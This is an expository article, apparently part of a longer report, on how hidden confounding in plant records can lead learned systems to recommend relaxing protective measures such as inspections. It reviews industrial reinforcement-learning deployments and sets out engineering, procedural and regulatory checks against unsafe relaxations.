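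Learning from a controller's log is safer only if the log is complete and the learning method does not guess about settings that do not appear in it. Operators override controllers, change their targets and switch them off for repairs, and if the log omits the reasons, human judgement becomes a hidden confounder again. Many controllers also respond to the recent history of a measurement, so the learning method needs that history as well as the current value. Randomly changing the settings solves both problems, so a few hours of small, deliberate variation can be more informative than months of routine operation.

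### A data centre that learned only from records

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller without a simulator or live experiments. They used roughly 320,000 records, taken at five-minute intervals, from two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. The records covered about 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. Conventional feedback controllers had run the cooling, and some had kept their fan speeds almost constant for long periods. The records included the servers' power consumption and the temperature of the incoming water, two important reasons for cooling harder.

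The new policy sets the fan speed and water valve of every cooling unit, which makes 22 settings in a room with 11 units. Its reward falls with energy use and with temperature. For each sensor in the cold aisles, the passages that supply air to the servers, the temperature penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − 25)),

where T is the temperature and 25°C is the limit. If T is in degrees Celsius, the expression equals 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. The penalty grows smoothly through the limit, so in principle a large enough energy saving could outweigh a small breach. During training, the method also discourages actions that differ much from those in the records.

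The data centre's operator first let the researchers control only four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all of them. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, the researchers observed no breach of the 25°C limit. The units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14 to 21%. The policy usually saved energy by slowing the fans, which relaxed one protective measure, while opening the water valves slightly wider, which strengthened another. In a 48-hour comparison, the cold aisles became slightly cooler.

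The researchers matched periods by server load but did not assign them at random. They ran all the units under the new policy for one to two days per room in late October and November, while the comparison periods under the old controllers were in May. Season could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because energy use also fell when the policy took over while server load and incoming water temperature stayed stable. The savings cover the units inside the rooms but not the chillers that supply them. In the first room, the 21% saving is about 5 kW, while the servers draw more than 550 kW.

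Because the data centre could not tolerate overheating, Zhan and colleagues compared other methods on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method, repeatedly broke the limit even though it assigns lower values to actions rarely seen in the records.

### Advice for coal-fired power stations

Hidden confounding is a greater concern for DeepThermal, a system that learned from the decisions of human operators. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe the system's use at four coal-fired power stations in China, where it recommends settings for the valves and baffles that regulate coal, air and water. They trained it on one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors. The reward gives 80% weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. A separate constraint is meant to keep the expected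 penalty for breaking limits on load, pressure and temperature below a threshold.

The paper acknowledges that sensors miss some conditions because parts of the boiler are too hot and the pressure is too high. Operators may have noticed some of what the sensors missed. If they added air whenever they saw unrecorded signs of incomplete burning, extra air would be correlated with poor combustion in the logs. A system trained on those logs might then advise less air, which would reduce the boiler's safety margin against unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide.

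No accurate simulator of the boilers existed, so the researchers trained one on the operators' records and used it to generate further training data. They discarded simulated steps where a tiny change in the inputs greatly altered the prediction, and they reduced the reward for actions unlike those in the records. If operators had often added air for unrecorded reasons, the simulator could reproduce the resulting misleading pattern despite both measures.

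DeepThermal did not experiment on the boilers. In the tests, operators carried out its recommendations for one to two hours, and the boilers' highest efficiency was 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above the starting value. A gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But efficiency fluctuates even when nobody changes anything, so the highest reading in an hour will nearly always exceed the first one. A fairer test would randomly assign many periods to run with or without the advice and compare average efficiency.

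The paper reports that operation remained safe but does not say how often limits were breached. At one station, the oxygen content of the flue gas fell in all three tests, which suggests that the boiler was burning coal with less excess air. Efficiency improved at the same time, so the change may well have been sound, but two hours is too short to reveal slow damage such as corrosion. Operators can reject a recommendation when they notice something the sensors miss, which makes the system safer but also means that the results might not hold if the same policy controlled the boiler directly.

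### Chemical plants that trained controllers in simulators

A physics-based simulator can avoid most confounding because it calculates the effects of an action from equations, not from operators' past choices. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa used a simulator to train a controller for a distillation column in Yokkaichi. The column produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a former JSR plant now owned by ENEOS Materials. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible.

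Accounts differ on how the simulator was built. Yokogawa (2022) says the plant model came from design information and engineers then checked the controller against past and live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report on a talk at the company's 2026 user conference, says the team built the simulator using actual plant data. If engineers fitted the simulated valve effects to operators' records, some confounding could have returned.

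For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the column by itself for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeovers and no off-specification product. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, and ENEOS reports no problems related to the model. Fixed rules restrict the controller's actions, operators can switch it off, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions).

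Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than was previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The announcement does not describe how the companies allowed for differences in weather or raw material, so the figure is less reliable than the savings from the alternating-day trials.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers had again trained the controllers in a simulator, and introduced them in three phases. Cook (2025) reports in the trade press that the plant now uses 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. Circulating less amine could leave the plant with less in reserve when the incoming gas is unusually acidic, so the quality of the treated gas matters as much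 as the savings. A detailed evaluation was still under way, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

### Why a lack of reported accidents is weak evidence

None of these accounts reports an accident caused by misleading advice to weaken protection. But developers and their customers wrote most of them, and companies are more likely to publicise projects that worked. The systems also haven't run long enough to reveal rare accidents. By the 3/n bound, 2,000 hours without a temperature breach are compatible with up to about 13 breaches a year, even if every hour counts as independent evidence. Four years without an accident at one distillation column are compatible with an average of up to three accidents every four years.

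Confounding would also be hard to recognise after an accident. Suppose a refinery inspects a pipe less often on a model's advice and the pipe later bursts. Investigators might name corrosion and a long inspection interval as the causes. To find the confounding, they would have to ask whether engineers had left other pipes in the training records uninspected for so long because those pipes were in good condition. They would need the training data, the model and its original recommendation, which the company may not have kept if years had passed.

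Other safeguards can hide bad advice by preventing accidents, as when an interlock blocks a dangerous action. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often their safeguards rejected an action, how often control returned to the old system and how often operators intervened.

Success in controlling temperature or liquid levels is also weak evidence that a learned system can safely reduce inspections or overhauls. If a server room becomes too warm, sensors detect it within minutes and the controller can increase the cooling. But after a skipped inspection, a crack may grow for years without producing any signal in the records. Even in the commercial buildings, Luo and colleagues did not let the learned system choose the order in which the chillers started, because the plant could change that order only every few weeks and predicting the effects that far ahead was too different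 from the system's other tasks.

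## Checks before a protective measure is relaxed

If a plant follows advice to inspect less, evidence that the advice was bad may take years to appear, so the plant has to examine the advice first. The checks can begin with the training records and end with formal approval. Engineering review and formal approval are established industrial practice. The checks on the records come from causal analysis and the medical cases, and nobody seems to have measured how many unsafe relaxations these checks would stop in a plant.

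### A written account of past decisions

Before developers train a model, the people who assigned protection should write down which facts they considered, when they made exceptions and which of those facts are in the database. Asking about real cases helps because people often remember the official rule better than what they did. The compressor company could pick ten machines at random from those on weekly inspection and ten from those on monthly inspection, and ask the engineers to explain each choice. On average, about seven of the ten on weekly inspection would be worn, and probably none of the ten on monthly inspection. The engineers would soon mention wear, and somebody could then notice that the database has no column for it.

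Explaining why some machines in the training data had little protection also fills a gap in the system's design. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report on AI and functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report points out that in machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the written specification that engineers would otherwise test. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether the data specify safe behaviour.

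The company can check the engineers' account of how they set maintenance intervals against the work orders. Suppose the engineers say they set the interval by age and load, but the work orders show different intervals for machines of the same age and load. Then either the account leaves out a reason or the engineers chose partly at random. If a reason is missing, the company can start recording it, calculate how strong its influence would have to be to change the recommendation, or try the relaxation in stages.

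### Refusing to advise

Most prediction software returns a number for any machine, even one unlike all those in its records. A safer program would recommend relaxing protection only if enough comparable machines had already run with the weaker protection. The plant can set the minimum according to the risk it needs to rule out. By the 3/n bound, it takes about 60 machine-months without a failure to show that a kind of machine has less than a 5% chance of failing in a given month.

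This check depends on the definition of "comparable". The compressor records contain 740 machines on monthly inspection and 260 on weekly, so without the wear column the program would find plenty of both and give its advice. With the column, it would find only 20 worn machines on monthly inspection, six of which fail in a month.

A hazard analysis is a better starting point than the columns that happen to exist in the data. In the process TR 5469 describes, engineers first list the dangerous situations, then check whether the data include each one in all its reasonable variations and in sufficient numbers. A hazard analysis of the compressors would almost certainly include a worn machine that fails between inspections. When the analysts looked for such machines in the database, they would find no way to identify them.

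The technical report also suggests correcting an unintended imbalance in the data by collecting more, simulating more or removing some. This can help with rare situations, but it does not remove confounding. If the company deleted the records of 480 randomly chosen machines on monthly inspection to make the two groups the same size, the expected failure rates would still be 2.8% and 7.2%.

If a measure has always been mandatory, the program would never recommend relaxing it, and engineers would have to decide using physical models, tests or the kind of reasoning that led airlines to abandon most of their overhauls.

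### Rules that work in one direction

A plant can let a learned system add protection by itself but require a person to approve any reduction. Managers can see what an unnecessary inspection costs, but the harm from a missing inspection may stay hidden until something breaks. In the earlier example of the vibrating pumps, the model trained on the second year's records would have proposed ending the repairs. Under this rule, crews would have continued them while a reviewer asked why the estimated risk had dropped from 30% to 3%.

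The plant has to measure reductions against the last approved level of protection, because otherwise a series of changes that are each too small to need approval could add up to a large reduction. If the system could lengthen a seven-day interval by 5% each month without approval, the interval would reach 30 days after two and a half years.

Additions can also weaken protection elsewhere. If the number of inspectors is fixed, an extra visit to one machine means a missed visit to another, so the rule should apply to the whole schedule. More alarms may distract operators from the important ones. If additions are automatic while reductions need approval, protection will tend to grow even where it does no good. Giving each addition a review date would limit this, provided the protection stays in place until someone has reviewed it.

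TR 5469 describes a related arrangement for controllers, in which a separate function without AI keeps the learned system within a safe range. It warns that if the limits are too tight, the system will merely copy the limiter and provide no benefit. For the compressors, the system could choose any interval up to seven days without approval but would need approval for anything longer. The rule's value depends on the reviewers, because they must judge whether a longer interval is safe.

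### Models that cannot favour less protection

Developers can also build a model so that more protection never raises the predicted risk. If f is the predicted risk and a the amount of protection, the constraint is

∂f/∂a ≤ 0.

For the compressors, this means the predicted failure rate under weekly inspection cannot exceed the rate under monthly inspection. DNV's position paper *AI + Safety* recommends such constraints for engineering models, along with upper limits on predictions and restrictions on how a curve bends. According to the paper, known physical constraints make a model more reliable outside its training data. The paper likens the method to putting a black box inside a white one.

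The constraint prevents the model from predicting that less inspection reduces failures, but the model can still lead to a dangerous recommendation. When the developers fit the constrained model to the compressor records without the wear column, it cannot reproduce the recorded failure rates of 7.2% under weekly inspection and 2.8% under monthly. The closest fit that satisfies the constraint gives both groups the fleet average, 3.9%. The model then predicts that inspecting less will cause no extra failures, so a company that wants to save money would still switch to monthly inspection, which would cause about 37 extra failures a month.

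A stronger constraint could require the predicted risk under monthly inspection to be at least double the risk under weekly inspection. The best fit would then be about 2.2% under weekly inspection and 4.5% under monthly, compared with true rates of 2.8% and 7.6%. These estimates are closer, but the size of the effect now comes from the engineers' assumption, not the records. Caruana and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they considered editing the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

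The constraint can also be wrong. If opening a machine sometimes introduces faults, as Waddington suspected the bombers' 50-hour services did, more maintenance really can raise the risk. A constrained model cannot show this, so it would support keeping a harmful service. Engineers therefore need a physical reason to believe that the measure cannot do harm before they impose the constraint.

### Engineering review

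Reviewers can estimate the effect of an inspection from how the machine fails, without using the confounded records. Suppose a damaged compressor bearing vibrates noticeably for 21 days before it breaks, and an inspector has an 80% chance of noticing the vibration on each visit. Weekly inspection gives three chances, so inspectors miss 0.8% of damaged bearings. If visits are 30 days apart, there is only a 70% chance that one falls within those 21 days, so inspectors miss 44%. A model that estimates fewer failures under monthly inspection must then be wrong about this type of failure, however accurate its forecasts have been.

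The calculation needs good figures for the warning time and the chance of detection. Test rigs or examinations of removed parts might supply them. It also assumes that inspectors' mistakes on successive visits are independent. If some bearings give signs that nobody would recognise, extra visits help less than the calculation predicts.

*AI + Safety* likewise calls for combining data with physical knowledge. It gives the example of a model trained only on golf shots from Earth, which would choose the wrong club for a long shot on the Moon. The club that produces the shortest shots on Earth would produce the longest there, because the Moon has almost no air. Detailed physical simulations are often too slow to run during a decision, so the paper proposes fast approximations with uncertainty estimates, and further simulations concentrated near the boundary between safe and unsafe operation.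 For inspections, that boundary would lie where the interval between inspections approaches the warning time.

A physical model can be wrong too, and its errors may be as hard to notice as a hidden confounder. But physical models and learned systems usually fail for different reasons, so a disagreement between them is a good reason to delay relaxing a protective measure.

### Management of change

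Management of change is the procedure a plant uses to assess and authorise a modification before making it. In the United States, OSHA's process safety management rule for dangerous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except when they replace something with an equivalent. Before a change, employers must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. They must also inform and train the affected workers before the process or the changed part of it starts up.

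Advice from a learned system can go through this procedure like any other proposal. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries recommend this for systems that only give advice. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise more caution with systems that control equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

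A relaxation could bypass the procedure in two ways. Maintenance software might lengthen an interval by issuing fewer work orders, without anyone treating this as a change. Or a supplier might install a retrained model as a routine update, although it alters the intervals of hundreds of machines. A plant can prevent both by defining every longer interval and every new version of the model as a change. TR 5469 similarly advises developers to plan for foreseeable changes during development, with a protocol for changing the model and a list of the actions each change requires.

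The procedure also does not guarantee that anyone will check for confounding. A manager could enter the model's accuracy on held-out records as the technical basis and attach thousands of correct predictions. The form should instead require the manager to state who had the weaker protection, why they had it, and what evidence other than the maintenance records supports the change.

### What an independent safety system catches

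If bad advice passes every review, a plant may still have automatic protection. A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. The international standard IEC 61511 covers such systems in the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants. A safety instrumented system needs to be independent enough of the ordinary control system that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. A learned system that changes inspection intervals should have no access to the safety system's limits.

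Suppose each compressor has a trip, a device that shuts it down when vibration becomes dangerous. If the company moved every machine to monthly inspection, the trips would still prevent many failures from becoming accidents, but they would have to act more often. If every failure requires a shutdown and a trip fails to respond one time in a hundred, the trips now miss about five failures a year. With every machine on monthly inspection, they would miss about nine.

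Usage Level C in TR 5469 covers AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level C is the better fit for a maintenance adviser, since its advice can change how often the trips must act. A supplier might claim that the adviser belongs in Level D, for AI that has no effect on the safety function, because it never acts on the trips directly, but Level C includes indirect effects.

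An automatic trip also works only if its sensors can detect the problem. A corroding pipe may give no unusual reading until it leaks, so a trip cannot replace the inspection that would have found the corrosion.

The protection is weakest when the plant relaxes the testing of the safety system itself. A shutdown valve can stay open for years and then stick when it should close. Nobody notices the fault until a test or an emergency. If such faults arise at a rate λ and the plant tests the valve at intervals of T, the valve is out of action for a fraction of the time equal to approximately

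λT / 2.

Plants tend to test valves more often if they handle dirty fluids, which makes the test records misleading. The following hypothetical figures show how.

| | Valves in clean service | Valves in dirty service |
|---|---|---|
| New faults per valve per year | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Time between tests | 4 years | 6 months |
| Tests that find a stuck valve | 4% | 4% |
| Time during which a valve is stuck | 2% | 2% |

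A model that compares test intervals would estimate the same failure rate at six months as at four years, which might indicate that all the valves could go four years between tests. At that interval, the dirty valves would be stuck 14% of the time instead of 2%. Because fewer tests find fewer faults, the plant's records could even appear to improve. With 100 dirty valves, six-monthly tests find about 7.8 stuck valves a year, while four-yearly tests would find about 6.8.

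The shutdown valves cannot reveal this mistake, because it affects whether they work. Engineers can find it by dividing the share of failed tests by the test interval, separately for clean and dirty valves, which shows that dirty valves develop faults eight times as fast. IEC 61511 requires plants to reassess test intervals periodically, taking account of past test results, plant experience and equipment deterioration. It also requires them to compare actual failure rates, and how often the system has to act, with the figures assumed in the design. A plant that pooled clean and dirty valves could meet both requirements and still choose the wrong interval.

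### The compressor recommendation, check by check

The model trained without the wear column recommends monthly inspection for all 1,000 compressors. The table shows what would happen to that recommendation if the company applied each check separately.

| Check | What the company would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written account of past decisions | Engineers kept most worn machines on weekly inspection, and the database omits wear | Stops it |
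| Overlap in the recorded columns | Hundreds of machines at each interval | Lets it through |
| Overlap measured against a hazard list | No way to identify worn machines in the data | Stops it |
| One-way rule | Inspections would become rarer | Holds it for approval |
| Constraint on the model | No predicted difference between the intervals | Lets it through |
| Engineering review | Monthly visits would miss many damaged bearings | Stops it if reviewers do the calculation |
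| Management of change | An accurate model offered as the technical basis | Stops it only if the form asks about past decisions |
| Automatic vibration trip | More shutdowns after the change | Reduces the harm but does not stop the change |

The checks that stop the recommendation all use knowledge from outside the database. Checks that examine only the recorded columns or the direction of the predicted effect do not stop it. The written account is probably the most useful for the effort, since it requires a few conversations and no new data, but it depends on engineers who remember their reasons and are willing to give them.

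Once the company records wear, a smaller proposal to move only the 80 sound machines still on weekly inspection to monthly inspection could pass. The records contain 720 sound machines on monthly inspection, the engineers can explain why those machines were inspected monthly, and the change is expected to cause 0.8 extra failures a month.

### What current documents require

None of the main documents a plant might consult mentions confounding as a reason to distrust advice to relax protection, but several contain requirements that would help detect it.

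DNV comes closest to addressing confounding. *AI + Safety* describes basing decisions on correlations alone as one of the main pitfalls of data analysis. DNV's description of a later research project is more direct: "To understand the effect of changes to a system we need causal models." Offshore Engineer reports that DNV's 2026 position paper on AI in energy networks concentrates on assurance, monitoring and governance. The report mentions concerns about data quality and model behaviour but not confounding.

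TR 5469 covers bias, incomplete data and drift at length, but its main text does not discuss how past protection can distort the outcomes in the data. According to the certification company Nemko, the report offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. A successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part will cover both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect against AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

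The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional plan to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. For incorrect predictions, the plan lists only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early, not the risk that it might leave a failing generator in service. One of the plan's measures of success is a 15% cut in maintenance costs, which a system could achieve by recommending too little maintenance.

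CISA also recommends that plants keep updating models with new operating data to make them more precise. As with the vibrating pumps, this can erase a warning sign if the data omit what crews did in response. The guidance recommends logging the system's inputs and outputs, but a plant would also need to log the crews' actions. The guidance also suggests looking for outliers in the system's predictions, but this would not detect confounding, because a confounded model can be wrong in the same way every day. The guidance is unusually firm that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

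OSHA's process safety rule requires plants to inspect and test equipment as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice indicate, and more often if operating experience shows a need. This requirement resembles a one-way rule because it does not list good operating experience as a separate reason to inspect less often. However, engineering practice can still permit longer intervals, and may itself draw on such experience. OSHA's rule covers only processes with more than specified amounts of dangerous chemicals, so it does not apply to many compressors.

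The EU Machinery Regulation (2023) requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to set the limits of safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Safety components that change their behaviour through machine learning need an independent assessment. These duties concern the design of machinery and would not normally govern how a plant schedules its inspections.

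The EU AI Act (2024) classes some AI safety components as high-risk, including those used in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect equipment or people, so a program that only advises on inspection intervals may not count as one. Providers of high-risk systems must state their assumptions about what the data represent, look for biases that could affect health and safety, and enable people to oversee the system. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The pump example has a similar feedback loop, although this requirement fits a system that learns continuously better than a model that a plant replaces once a year.

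The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Plants therefore have time to prepare, but meeting these duties would not by itself show that a recommendation to relax protection is sound.

### When reviewers agree too easily

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people approve whatever the model suggests. CISA warns that reliance on AI can make staff miss safety information that the system has missed, and can erode the skills they need to work without it. TR 5469 acknowledges that human supervision sometimes does not reduce risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who has not noticed black ice thinks an automated car is being too cautious and takes over. A manager who overrules a cautious maintenance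 system could make the same mistake.

Confounded advice is especially easy to approve because it agrees with the plant's records, it saves money, and the model behind it may have predicted failures correctly for years. Reviewers may notice an effect with the wrong sign but overlook one that has the right sign but is too small, as could happen with the pneumonia model.

Engineers could write down the interval they would choose, and their reasons, before they see the recommendation. A plant could also test its reviewers by mixing unsafe proposals in with the real ones. If the reviewers reject 12 of 20 test proposals, they would probably miss about 40% of similar ones, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 20% to 64%. The test proposals would have to be as persuasive as the real ones, and nobody should be able to carry them out by accident.

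Adding reviewers helps only if they do not all rely on the same information. Three checks that each catch 70% of unsafe proposals would together miss 2.7% if their errors were independent. If all three depend on one engineer's recollection of how the plant used to assign inspections, they could together miss 30%. The account of past decisions is therefore most useful if somebody writes it before the plant starts using the learned system, while the people who made those decisions still work there.

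### The cost of refusing every relaxation

A company could avoid all unsafe relaxations by approving none, but inspectors would then spend time on machines that hardly need them, and inspections can expose workers to danger. Marie Lindmark Sandøy of the operator Lundin Energy Norway, quoted by DNV, describes how uncertainty leads to caution. Conventional simulations seemed too pessimistic compared with sensor data, but models based on those data missed dangerous behaviour that had not yet occurred. With neither model adequate, she concluded, "we are left with conservatism to offset the uncertainty".

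In the compressor fleet, the cost of preventing a failure varies widely between machines. Moving a machine from weekly to monthly inspection saves 40 visits a year. The company makes about 330 extra visits for each failure it prevents among the 80 sound machines on weekly inspection, and about 17 among the 180 worn ones. If a visit costs $200 and a failure costs $20,000 and injures nobody, preventing one failure costs about $67,000 among the sound machines and $3,300 among the worn ones. The company would be right to relax inspection of the sound machines but not the worn ones.

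How much a plant checks should depend on how bad a failure could be and how quickly the plant could restore the protection. For a cheap pump with a spare, a written account and a small trial may be enough. If a failure could release toxic gas, the plant should require every check, along with physical evidence that does not come from its maintenance records. A plant that refuses to relax a measure should state what evidence would change the decision, such as a wear survey or a bench test of removed parts, and who will collect it.
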